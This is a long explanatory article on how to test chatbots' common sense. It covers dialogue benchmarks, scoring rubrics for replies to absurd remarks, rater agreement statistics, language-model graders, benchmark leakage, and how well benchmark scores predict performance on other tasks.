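Reversing a reply doesn't always make it nonsensical. In another dialogue, a speaker refuses a request and says they are annoyed. The valid reply tells them to think before they say no, and the reversed one tells them to think before they say yes. One worker objected that the speaker had already said no, but that objection applies equally to the valid reply. Because the workers saw only reversed replies, the data can't show how often they would have criticised valid ones.

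The repair task also lacks a control, because every reply in it needs repairing. It therefore doesn't test whether a model can detect a bad reply, and a model could do well by learning to reverse the meaning of whatever it is given. Richardson and colleagues tried to prevent this by having ChatGPT reword the bad replies before the test, but reversing their meaning would still work. A tester could fix the problem by mixing in valid replies and asking the model which ones need changing.

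Human judges preferred replies from a model trained on SYNDICOM to ChatGPT's 56.5% of the time. They chose the reply that seemed more human-like and natural, so the result is only weak evidence about common sense.

Language models might make such tests cheaper to build, but the evidence so far is modest. In *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, Estecha-Garitagoitia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new lines for existing dialogues. Each line had to express one of 12 relations, such as what needed to happen before the conversation. They then had GPT-4 identify each line's relation. For lines it had written itself, its first choice was right 24% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The relations' definitions overlap, which may explain some errors, but people would still need to check any test items made this way.

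### A conversation has no list of answers

The main limitation of these sets is that most use multiple choice, which tests whether a model can recognise a good reply, while most testers want to know whether it can produce one. For example, if a user says that their fish has eaten their cat, one of the options might be to ask whether they meant it the other way round. A model that picks this option might not ask the question in an open conversation.

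In SaliTrap, models often noticed the problem with a plan but went along with it anyway, so multiple-choice scores probably overstate how much common sense a model shows in conversation. They can also understate it, because a model gets no credit for a sensible reply that isn't among the options.

Testers can narrow the gap by removing the answer options. They could give a chatbot the restaurant conversation from MuTual and have it write the man's next line. MuTual's wrong replies could then guide the scoring, which would check whether the chatbot's line treats the woman as a customer and fits the fact that she is pleased. Comparing these results with the multiple-choice score on the same items would show how much the options had helped. However, someone would have to judge every reply.

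Even without the answer options, these sets don't test whether a chatbot objects to nonsense, because their conversations mostly make sense. BrainBench has a category of five questions with false premises. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 got all five right every time, while GPT-4o Mini scored 7%. But the category has no matching questions with true premises, and BullshitBench may have the same weakness. RPCBench has good controls but covers only requests for recommendations. To test responses to absurd remarks in ordinary chat, a tester will probably still have to write pairs like those about the goldfish and the python.

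The choice of set should follow from the claim that the tester wants to make.

| Claim to test | Format that can support it | Where to start | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows everyday facts | Separate multiple-choice questions | Physical IQA, Social IQA | Leading models may all score near the top |
| The model uses those facts when a detail is misleading | Separate questions with free answers, in minimal pairs | CORE-100 for pairs, BrainBench for ideas | Hard questions don't give an everyday failure rate |
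| The model understands a conversation it reads | Questions about a dialogue, with and without the dialogue | DREAM, CICEROv2 | Many DREAM questions don't need common sense |
| The model has a sense of how long things take | Filling in a time | TimeDial | No blanks for words like "tomorrow" |
| The model can recognise a sensible reply | Choosing the next line | MuTual | Some replies give themselves away |
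| The model writes sensible replies | Free replies that people rate | Situations from Commonsense-Dialogues | Scoring takes work |
| The model can find and repair a bad reply | A mixture of good and bad replies | SYNDICOM, with its valid replies added | Some "valid" replies are odd too |
| The model objects to absurd remarks | Free replies to absurd and merely unusual remarks | New pairs, with RPCBench as a model for the controls | A model may object to everything |

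## Scoring open-ended replies

Raters have to interpret a chatbot's open-ended reply to an absurd remark before they can score it. LaMDA's reply to a remark about a stressed dog that paints, "I didn't know dogs could paint!", is hard to mark as a pass or a fail because it expresses surprise but doesn't question the claim. Richardson and Heck counted it as a failure, but a rater who took the whole exchange as a joke might pass it.

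A rubric with several categories avoids forcing that choice. The replies below are invented.

| Category | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Says that the claim is false or doubtful | "Dogs can't paint, so I think something else is going on." |
| Asks | Checks what the user means | "Do you mean he walks through wet paint?" |
| Plays along knowingly | Adds something that makes sense only as a joke | "He must be in his blue period. Are you out of biscuits?" |
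| Accepts | Treats the claim as true | "Painting is a great way to relax." |

Under these definitions, LaMDA's reply belongs in "accepts" because nothing in it depends on the claim being absurd. The rule will misclassify some deadpan jokes, but raters can apply it without guessing the chatbot's intent. If the user asks for help with a plan, the rubric needs a fifth category for replies that point out the problem and then help anyway, as many did in SaliTrap.

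Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 absurd remarks, with these invented results.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 10 | 40 |
| Asks | 40 | 10 |
| Plays along knowingly | 30 | 0 |
| Accepts | 20 | 50 |

If only objections and questions count as passes, Chatbot A and Chatbot B both score 50%. If the tester also counts knowing jokes, Chatbot A scores 80% and Chatbot B still scores 50%. Someone choosing an assistant for practical advice might prefer the first standard, while someone choosing a companion for idle chat might prefer the second. Readers can apply either standard if the tester publishes the count for each type of reply.

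### Instructions, blinding and agreement

Raters need to know what to ignore as well as what to look for. Zhou and colleagues had three people score each reply for common sense from 1 to 10, and told them to give little weight to grammar or fluency. Without that instruction, a rater could easily give a high score to a well-written reply that makes no sense.

A ten-point scale may be less precise than it looks. Across the models, the variance of the reply scores ranged from 8.7 to 12.4. If all ten scores had been equally common, it would have been 8.25. The scores must therefore have clustered towards the two ends, so the raters were probably making something close to a pass-or-fail judgement. Named categories would have recorded more about the replies.

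Blinding means hiding information that could sway a rater, such as which model wrote a reply or what result the tester expects. Raters still have to read the user's remark, so they will usually know whether it was absurd or just unusual. This is another reason to ask them what the reply does ("Does it question the claim?") rather than whether it is correct.

At least two people should rate the same replies independently. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of replies they label the same way, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

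kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Li and colleagues had two people judge 300 free-form answers to prompts from HOB, their broad stress test, and the two agreed on 92% of them. The sample contained roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so chance agreement was about 50% and kappa was (0.92 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.84. If a chatbot accepted nearly everything, and each rater put 95% of its replies in "accepts", chance agreement would be 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, and the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.16. The raters would rarely agree on which replies were the exceptions, which are the ones the tester cares about.

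When people rate replies on a scale, researchers often measure their agreement with a correlation instead. In *ACCENT*, Ghazarian, Shao and colleagues (2023) had three people rate each of 300 chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for common sense about events. The correlation between each person's scores and the average of the others' was 0.58, which the researchers called acceptable. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone ranked the replies in the same order.

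Ghazarian and colleagues had asked the same raters for a general common sense score before introducing the idea of events. The two scores had a correlation of 0.86, which they took as a sign that common sense about events is a key part of common sense overall. However, each pair of scores came from one person, so the correlation may partly reflect raters sticking to their first impression.

### Who decides what common sense is

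High agreement between three raters shows only that those three people agree. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) tested how widely people share such judgements, using 2,046 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person read 50 statements from a set of 4,407, and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Twelve of the 21 people who judged "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it.

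There was no answer key. A person's score depended on how often their own view matched the majority's (consensus) and how often they correctly predicted the majority's view (awareness):

score = √(consensus × awareness)

Nguyen and colleagues scored 35 language models in the same way, and 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The scoring also favored people because the majority view came from people, although they report that an alternative calculation designed to address this gave similar results.

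The findings about people are more useful to a tester. Nguyen and colleagues also scored each statement by how widely people agreed about it. When they randomly split the participants into two halves and calculated the scores separately for each half, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.60.

The correlation of 0.60 between the two halves is low partly because small panels give unstable scores. About 23 people judged each statement, so each half had only 11 or 12. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of a larger panel, gives (2 × 0.60) ÷ (1 + 0.60), or 0.75, for the full panel. Another reason is that nearly two-thirds of the statements were opinions, such as "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love". People agreed more about the facts, and would probably agree even more about questions such as whether a goldfish can eat a cat.

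A tester should still say who the raters were and report how they split, not just the majority view. It also helps to use the second question and ask raters whether most people would question a remark. A rater whose own dog paints might accept the remark about the painting dog but would probably expect other people to question it.

Benchmark makers can misjudge what most people think. *Plausibly Problematic Questions* collected 5,000 ratings of how plausible the answers to 250 multiple-choice questions were.

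*Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) reports that the answer people found most plausible differed from the official one for more than a fifth of the questions.

### Strict raters and lenient raters

*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) measured how much human labels vary from person to person. It used a framework that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors had applied to decisions such as criminal sentencing. In this framework, level noise is the variation between raters' averages, which arises when some raters are stricter than others. Pattern noise arises when raters differ over particular items, even if they are equally strict on average.

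Kejriwal and colleagues found both kinds of noise in two groups of labellers. Six people labelled 2,379 prompts about everyday situations such as camping trips, and 244 online workers judged whether 2,000 sentences, such as "He drinks apple", were plausible. The noise could change the estimated performance of a person by almost 10% and that of ChatGPT by more than 4%.

Some of this variation may have causes other than different ideas of common sense. The six people spent only a few seconds on each prompt, taking 15 to 35 minutes over each set of 224 to 340. The online workers judged different sentences, about 41 each on average. Half of all the sentences were meant to be plausible, but a worker's batch might contain more or fewer, so the workers' averages would typically vary by about eight percentage points even if none of them made mistakes.

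Level noise, the variation in how strict raters are, can create a false difference between models. Suppose a strict rater counts 30% of a set of replies as objections and a lenient one counts 50% of the same set. If each rater scores a different model, two identical models will appear 20 percentage points apart. Each rater should therefore score replies from every model, in random order.

### Two early automatic metrics

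Because human rating is slow and expensive, Zhou and colleagues built a metric in 2021 to predict human scores. It picked out the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the conversation and the reply, then counted the links between them in ConceptNet, both direct and through one other concept. DialoGPT, a language model trained on conversations, scored how plausible the reply was on its own and after the conversation. A small neural network learned to predict the human score from these numbers and the length of the reply.

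The correlation between the predictions and the human scores was 0.21, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledged left a large gap. The metric counted related words without checking what the reply said about them. If a user says that a fish ate their cat, "What?" is a better reply than "I hope your fish enjoyed the cat", but it could easily score lower because it contains no related words.

ACCENT, the metric that Ghazarian and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks at events instead of single words. One of their examples is a chatbot reply that treats an oxygen mask as something a person needs in order to paint. ACCENT scores a reply in four steps:

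1. A language model looks for 12 kinds of relation between events, either within the reply or between the reply and the previous line. Here it should find "PersonX likes to paint", the relation "needs", and "to get an oxygen mask".
2. COMET, a language model trained on the ATOMIC database, receives the first event and the relation and generates ten likely endings, such as "to get a paint brush".
3. ACCENT measures how similar the reply's ending is in meaning to each of the ten, and keeps the highest similarity.
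4. It averages these values over all the relations it found. If it found none, the reply gets 0.5.

Ghazarian and colleagues tested ACCENT on 100 replies to conversations between people and 100 replies to conversations between people and chatbots.

| Metric | Correlation with raters, human conversations | Correlation with raters, chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 metric, retrained | 0.01 | 0.16 |
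| ACCENT | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| ACCENT, with people doing step 1 | 0.42 | Not tested |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2021 metric, because Ghazarian and colleagues trained and tuned it on only 200 scored replies, compared with about 2,100 in the original study. With 100 test replies, the 95% interval for ACCENT's 0.30 is roughly 0.11 to 0.47. ACCENT ranked three chatbots in the same order as the raters, but a random ranking would match one time in six.

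The last row suggests that step 1 was a large part of the problem. When ACCENT reported a relation, it was right only 31% of the time. Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues also tried ACCENT on the lines that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote to express these 12 relations. Its first choice of relation was right 8% or 9% of the time, about the same as guessing. They didn't have people check that the lines expressed the intended relations, so some of the errors may not be ACCENT's.

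ACCENT has more serious limitations for testing responses to absurd remarks. It replaces words for people with "PersonX", so "My baby drove to work" could become "PersonX drives to work", which is sensible. A reply that accepts the claim and adds a likely consequence, such as the baby being tired, could then score well. Ghazarian and colleagues also left out replies of fewer than five words and replies consisting only of questions, so their results can't show how ACCENT would score a reply such as "Wait, how does a fish eat a cat?"

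### Language models as graders

Testers today are more likely to give the replies and a rubric to a language model. This is much quicker than human rating, and on some material the model's grades match people's nearly as often as people's grades match each other. In the study of 300 HOB answers, Qwen3-32B's grades matched each person's on an average of 89.7% of answers, while the two people's grades matched on 92%.

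Agreement was lower than average on the control questions, which have no hidden requirement. One person agreed with the grader on 87% of them and the other on 75%, compared with 89% to 97% on the other kinds of question. A grader that makes more mistakes on the controls can distort a paired test even if its overall agreement is high.

Li and colleagues showed that grading with a language model can go badly wrong. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100, their set of minimal pairs, after a program had already read off each model's choice. With one rubric, which contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, GPT-5.4's grades matched the program's results on all 480.

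The other rubric also described the hidden requirement, and used the same description for every version of a scenario. A grader might be told, for example, that a drive-through requires a vehicle, even when the question had been changed so that this no longer mattered. The grader agreed with the program on all 360 answers to questions where the requirement applied, but marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to the other questions as wrong.

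The models' true accuracy on the 120 answers to questions of the second kind was 80%, but the grader would have reported less than 1%. A tester who trusted the grader would have concluded that the models almost always applied requirements that weren't there. Yet the grader's overall agreement with the program was 80%, which might not look alarming. Telling a grader what an item is testing is an easy mistake to make because it seems helpful. Li and colleagues recommend writing a separate rubric for each version or not using a grader.

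This was one grader limited to very short answers, so another might do better. To find out, a tester can have people label a sample of replies, half to absurd remarks and half to controls, and check the grader's errors on each half separately.

Errors that are equally common on both kinds of remark do less damage. If h is the share of real objections that the grader recognises, and f is the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as objections, then

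measured selectivity = (h − f) × true selectivity

Model B in the goldfish and python example has objection rates of 75% and 8%, which give a selectivity of 0.67. A grader with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would report rates of 70% and 16.4%, a selectivity of about 0.54. Dividing by h − f, which is 0.8, recovers the original 0.67. If h and f differ between the two kinds of remark, as they would with a rubric like the one that misled GPT-5.4, the tester has to correct each rate separately before subtracting.

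### Extracting an answer that can be checked

CORE-100's main results were scored by a program, without a grader. Each model had to begin its reply with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B", and the program compared the letter with the answer key. Anyone who reruns the program on the same replies will get the same scores. The drawback is that the model has to choose between two given options.

Extraction can also count an answer as wrong because it is badly formatted. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, audited three social reasoning benchmarks, including Social IQA, and found scoring procedures that prioritized the form of the output over the reasoning. This was a minor problem for CORE-100, because between 99.3% and 100% of each model's replies followed the format, and Li and colleagues excluded the rest instead of marking them wrong. They gave GPT-5.4 the simpler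 rubric and 24 replies that the program couldn't read, and it reached a verdict on 15 of them.

A tester can split the grading of replies to absurd remarks into steps that are easier to check, even though these replies have no answer letter to extract. The grader could copy out the exact words in which the chatbot objects or asks what the user means, or write "none". A program can then confirm that those words appear in the reply, and a person can read the extracts without knowing which model wrote them. People should also read a sample of the replies marked "none", because the grader may have missed some objections. If a grader counted LaMDA's reply as an objection, it would have to copy out "I didn't know dogs could paint!", and a person could reject that in a few seconds.

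## What a benchmark score predicts about conversation

Accurate scoring is of little use if the questions are faulty. HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the best of four endings for a short description, has many faulty questions. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) reported that people got more than 95% of the questions right and the best models less than 48%. The right endings came from video captions and how-to articles, while an early language model wrote the wrong ones.

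Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set. The model found language errors in 24% of the right endings, and in the wrong endings of 69% of the questions. In 85% of the questions, a wrong ending was absurd on its own, such as a recommendation of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. The model classified 8% of the questions as having more than one right ending. These rates rest on one model's labels, but its labels matched those of human checkers about as often as the checkers' labels matched each other.

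A model can sometimes rule out a wrong ending without reading the question. To test this, Chizhov and colleagues removed the questions and had ten models choose from the endings alone. Qwen 2.5 32B's score fell from 84% to 62%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the endings alone accounted for over three-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. For 18% of the questions, all ten models chose the right ending without seeing the question. Memorised answers are unlikely to be the main reason, because the models also kept many of their wrong answers without the questions.

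On average, 68% of a model's answers stayed the same without the question, but Chizhov and colleagues go too far in concluding that the question played no decisive part in those cases. Two unrelated sets of answers with scores of 84% and 62% would agree on about 54% of the questions, mostly because both would often be right. An ending can also be both the most sensible one on its own and the best fit for the question. The score without the question is a better measure of the problem, and it differs a lot between benchmarks. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B.

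| Set | Normal score | Score without the question | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79% | 65% | 25% |
| Physical IQA | 86% | 77% | 50% |
| WinoGrande | 59% | 50% | 50% |

WinoGrande passes this check because its options are single words, which don't reveal the correct answer. Some of the 77% on Physical IQA may still reflect common sense, as with TimeDial's 20-hour walk to the office.

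### Changing the wording

Models score lower on WinoGrande when its sentences are reworded. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote the sentences in WinoGrande's validation set so that the blank came last. In the example about the piano and the door, "because the ___ was too wide" might become "because of the width of the ___". Anyone who understands the first version should find the second just as easy. But all ten models in the main comparison scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on the rewritten sentences. LLaMA 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and OPT 1.3B fell from 60% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

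The scoring also changed, so the rewording may not be the only cause. For the original sentences, the researchers filled the blank with each option and compared the probabilities the model gave to the words that followed. The new versions end with the blank, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the options themselves. This could favour a common word such as "door" over a rarer one such as "piano". Gevers and colleagues think the new scoring measures the ability better and say that it could explain the drop. Either way, LLaMA 2 70B's 78% depends partly on wording or scoring choices that have nothing to do with common sense.

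### Leaked questions

The models might also have done better on the original sentences because they had memorised them. Gevers and colleagues searched the training data of two other model families and found 22 of the sentences (1.7%) in LLaMA 1's data, all from academic papers, and none in Pythia's. Pythia 12B's score still fell from 63% to 52% on the reworded sentences, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

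Other benchmarks have leaked much more. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, in order, with their options and the right answers. It reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of simple science questions such as what predators eat, while the other three models reproduced none of it.

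ERNIE scored 98.6% on OpenBookQA, but only 14.2% when the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong. The lower figure doesn't show what it would have scored without the leak, because it might have got many of those questions right anyway. It was right on about 97% of the questions it didn't reproduce, which made up 14.6% of the test (14.2 ÷ 14.6). Either it is good at such questions or it was trained on those too, and the score doesn't show which.

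None of the four models reproduced a complete question from HellaSwag or Physical IQA. Each reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but this is weak evidence of a leak because WinoGrande contains pairs of sentences that differ in one word, and a model given one can infer the other. Finding no leak doesn't prove that the training data were clean either, because the method catches only what a model happens to write. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used a different check, which flagged only 38 of HellaSwag's questions but 46.6% of those in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

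HellaSwag's source material can end up in a model's training data even if its questions don't. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, found that 19% of HellaSwag's items from the how-to site WikiHow had an exact match in the training data of another model family, OLMo 2. A small OLMo 2 model scored 76.7% on the matching items and 72.4% on all the WikiHow items. Most of the other models tested also did slightly better on the matching items, so the leak probably explains only part of that gap.

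The Gaperon team deliberately trained some of its own models on benchmark test questions. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, rose from 42% to 72%. On StoryCloze, which was left out of the training, its score started at 74% and rose by no more than one point. Another language model judged the trained model's stories to be somewhat less coherent and original. The training did raise the score on a set of healthcare questions that was also left out, by up to 17 points. But someone who saw only the CommonsenseQA scores would have overestimated how much common sense the model had gained.

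### How often benchmark makers check

In Bean and colleagues' review, 29 experts found that basic checks were often missing. Of the 445 papers, 78% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest can't easily tell a real difference between models from luck. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

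These figures cover language-model benchmarks of every kind, and they depend on the reviewers' judgement. Agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged only 0.52 after correcting for chance. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers keep some questions unpublished, check for contamination, and study whether a model's errors come from the ability being tested or from something else, such as the answer format.

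Only 31% of the papers compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. This comparison may be the most useful check for someone choosing a chatbot, because even a benchmark with faulty questions could predict which models do well elsewhere.

### Comparing benchmark scores with other tasks

Gevers and Daelemans ran 23 open models on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA, and on a repaired version of each. The repaired versions were WinoWhat, based on WinoGrande; GoldenSwag, which keeps about 1,500 of HellaSwag's questions; a filtered Social IQA; and a reworded Physical IQA. They also tested the models on eight other tasks that require unstated knowledge.

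| Task | What the model has to work out | Items |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What follows from a character's mistaken belief | 192 |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a speaker is using | 100 |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating it | 121 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 |
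| TimeDial | Which time fits a conversation | 60 |
| TRIP | Whether physical events in a story make sense | 100 |

The simplest way to compare a benchmark with a task is a rank correlation. The researchers rank the models by their benchmark scores, rank them again by their task scores, and measure how well the two orders match. If no models tie, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

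where n is the number of models. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The correlation between WinoGrande and False Beliefs was 0.88. For two of the models picked at random, the one with the higher WinoGrande score would do better on False Beliefs roughly 85% of the time. But this correlation was unusually high. Physical IQA had the highest average correlation across the eight tasks, at only 0.38. At that level, the model with the higher benchmark score would do better on the task about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

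Comparing eight benchmarks with eight tasks gives 64 pairs, and about three would look significant by chance. After correcting for this, Gevers and Daelemans found positive correlations mainly for False Beliefs and TRIP, and less consistently for SARC7. For Implicature, some of the significant correlations were negative, so models that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse on those tasks.

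A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six positions on average. That is not much better than chance, since two unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by an average of 7.7 positions. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically shared about one model, or none.

### Repaired benchmarks

Repairing the benchmarks didn't make them better predictors. GoldenSwag and the repaired versions of Social IQA and Physical IQA ranked the models in nearly the same order as the originals, so their predictions could hardly differ. WinoWhat changed the order, but its correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original WinoGrande.

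Repairing a benchmark makes a model's score easier to interpret, because the model can't get the right answer by avoiding a wrong one like "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl". But the repaired version adds little for someone who only wants to know which of two models is likely to do better on another task.

### Separating common sense from general ability

A benchmark score might predict performance on another task only because larger and better-trained models do well on both. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that model size predicts benchmark scores very strongly. When researchers try to extract separate abilities from a large set of scores, they often end up measuring little more than size.

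Gevers and Daelemans therefore added three benchmarks that don't focus on common sense, as controls. One tests grammar, one tests mathematics and formal logic, and one has difficult science questions. They then calculated partial correlations, which show whether two scores are related after allowing for other factors. For example, they used each model's size, family and control scores to predict its ranks on HellaSwag and TRIP, and noted how far its actual ranks were from the predictions. The partial correlation is positive if models that rank higher than predicted on HellaSwag also tend to do so on TRIP.

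None of the partial correlations was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the one between HellaSwag and TRIP was large. With only 23 models and so many controls, a partial correlation had to be above roughly 0.5 to be significant even before the correction. The study therefore doesn't settle whether the benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability.

### Predicting an unfamiliar family of models

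Another test is closer to what someone choosing a new model needs. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a formula to five of the six model families and used it to predict the task scores of the sixth, then repeated this until they had left out each family once. They measured success with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average)

An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than predicting the average score for every model, and a negative value means they are worse than that. The table shows how well the formula predicted accuracy on the two most predictable tasks.

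| Task | R² from size and control scores | R² with commonsense scores added |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| TRIP | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Commonsense scores clearly improved the predictions, but they were still rough. With an R² of 0.48, the typical error is about 72% as large as it would be if the formula predicted the average for every model. The right-hand column also slightly overstates the formula's accuracy, because it shows the best of three versions, which used the original benchmarks, the repaired ones or both. Gevers and Daelemans treat these results as descriptive because there were only six families.

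For Presupposition, the best R² for accuracy was 0.24. Implicature, Indirect Requests and TimeDial had a positive R² on only one measure of performance, and the predictions for CEI and SARC7 were always worse than guessing the average.

Across the whole study, benchmarks correlated more weakly with tasks on the same subject than with other tasks. One would expect the opposite, with Social IQA best at predicting tasks about feelings and beliefs, and Physical IQA best at predicting tasks about physical events. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP were easier to predict because, like the benchmarks, they require the model to choose the option that is consistent with a described situation. The other tasks depend more on what a speaker means.

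### Limits of the comparison

Small task sets make the results noisy, which tends to push correlations towards zero. With CEI's 31 items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. But noise can't fully explain the weak results, because Presupposition has more items than any other task and none of its positive correlations survived correction.

The models date from 2022 to 2024 and range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. This wide range probably makes the benchmarks look more useful than they would be for choosing between today's leading models, whose scores are much closer together.

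On both the benchmarks and the eight tasks, Gevers and Daelemans compared the probabilities (log-likelihoods) that a model gave to the possible answers, rather than having it write a reply. They chose this method because it is consistent and doesn't depend on how a reply is worded or graded. The study therefore tested only whether a model's success at choosing answers on a benchmark predicts its success at choosing them on other tasks. The link between benchmark scores and what a model writes in a conversation could well be weaker.

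### The same problem inside a conversation

Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, did test written replies. Their benchmark, BOULDER, has 800 travel problems, such as working out a hotel bill or finding the last train that arrives before sunset. Each problem has two versions. In one, the model gets only the question and the data it needs. In the other, it plays a travel assistant and answers the question at the end of a conversation in which the assistant has already looked up the same data.

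Most of the eight models averaged between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the standalone problems, and they scored substantially lower on the dialogue version. The drop was generally larger for small models such as Qwen3 4B, but it was statistically significant even for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kartáč and colleagues then changed one feature at a time to find the cause.

| Change | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
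| Put all the user's requests into one message | Rose |
| Add earlier turns to the standalone version | Fell |
| Remove the search and booking tools from the dialogue | Often rose, but not to the standalone level |
| Tell the model in the standalone version to be a friendly travel assistant | Fell for at least half the models |
| Remove instructions and tools for topics that didn't come up | Rose for some models and fell for others |
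| Tell the model in the dialogue to take more time over reasoning | Rose for some models, but a large gap remained |

The number of turns appears to be the main cause, since adding turns lowered scores and removing turns raised them. The models also wrote much shorter answers in the dialogue, even when nobody asked them to be brief. They often gave an answer first and justified it afterwards. Command A, for example, quoted a total of £780 for a hotel stay and then listed room charges that add up to £840. Sometimes a model guessed or said it couldn't do the calculation.

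Some of the mistakes involved common sense. If a hotel guest in a single room leaves a day early, the bill goes down, but if the guest is sharing a double room with someone who stays, it doesn't. When a guest in one conversation was going to arrive a day early, Qwen3 4B subtracted a night from the bill instead of adding one. It had solved the same problem correctly without the conversation, so someone who had seen only that answer would have had no reason to expect the mistake.

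Many of the other problems depend on arithmetic or map coordinates, where a model that skips intermediate steps is especially likely to make mistakes. Noticing that a goldfish can't eat a cat takes no calculation, so the drop for absurd remarks may be smaller. The models in the study also didn't reason privately before replying, because Kartáč and colleagues considered that too slow and costly for a travel assistant. Chatbots that do may show a smaller drop. The size of BOULDER's drop therefore doesn't carry over to everyday chat, but a tester can use the same method by sending the statements about the goldfish and the python in a fresh chat, sending them again after several turns of ordinary conversation, and comparing the model's selectivity.

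Even BOULDER's conversations were simpler than real ones. Kartáč and colleagues scripted the earlier turns, including the assistant's replies, so each model wrote only the final reply. In a real conversation, a chatbot also has to deal with its own earlier mistakes.

### What a high or low score supports

Suppose a chatbot's maker reports a score of 95% on HellaSwag. The score supports the claim that the model is good at choosing HellaSwag's endings. If the score falls sharply when the questions are removed, a tester can also say that the model uses the context. Gevers and Daelemans' results give some reason to expect the model to follow stories about mistaken beliefs and physical events better than a much weaker model would, but little reason to expect it to be better at recognising hints or sarcasm.

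The score doesn't show that the chatbot has 95% of a person's common sense, or that it will reply sensibly 95% of the time. It also doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a rival that scored 93%. With 10,042 questions, a two-point gap is too large to be sampling error, but Gemini found more than one right ending in 8% of the questions, so the whole gap could come from those questions.

A low score can also have causes other than poor common sense. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only slightly above 0.70 on BOULDER's standalone problems, lower than Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model. It often tried to write a computer program instead of solving the problem as the prompt asked, which is a fault in an assistant but doesn't show that the model is worse at everyday reasoning.

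Before drawing a conclusion from a low score, a tester should read a sample of the wrong answers and test the model on the same facts in another format. If the model repeats its mistakes, such as answering that a guest who arrives early needs fewer nights, the low score probably reflects a real weakness. The tester can then report that the model makes this kind of mistake on standalone questions, but should check separately whether the chat product built on it does too.

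## Testing the chatbot people use rather than the model behind it

LaMDA's tennis-ball role was unusually easy to spot. Users never see most of the layers that a chat product adds to its model. Testers need to know about those layers before making a claim about the product or the model.

### From message to reply

| Layer | What it can change | What a tester can see or control |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Which model answers | The plan and the model menu, but not always the model that wrote a particular reply |
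| System prompt | The tone and length of replies, and how the model treats odd remarks | Sometimes a published version, which the tester can't remove |
| Memory and custom instructions | What the model knows about the user | Usually an off switch |
| Reasoning and sampling settings | How long the model works on a reply, and how much replies vary | Sometimes a choice of reasoning level, with more controls in the API |
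| Tools, such as web search | What information the model can look up | Usually an off switch |
| Filters and formatting | What finally appears on the screen | Only the finished page |

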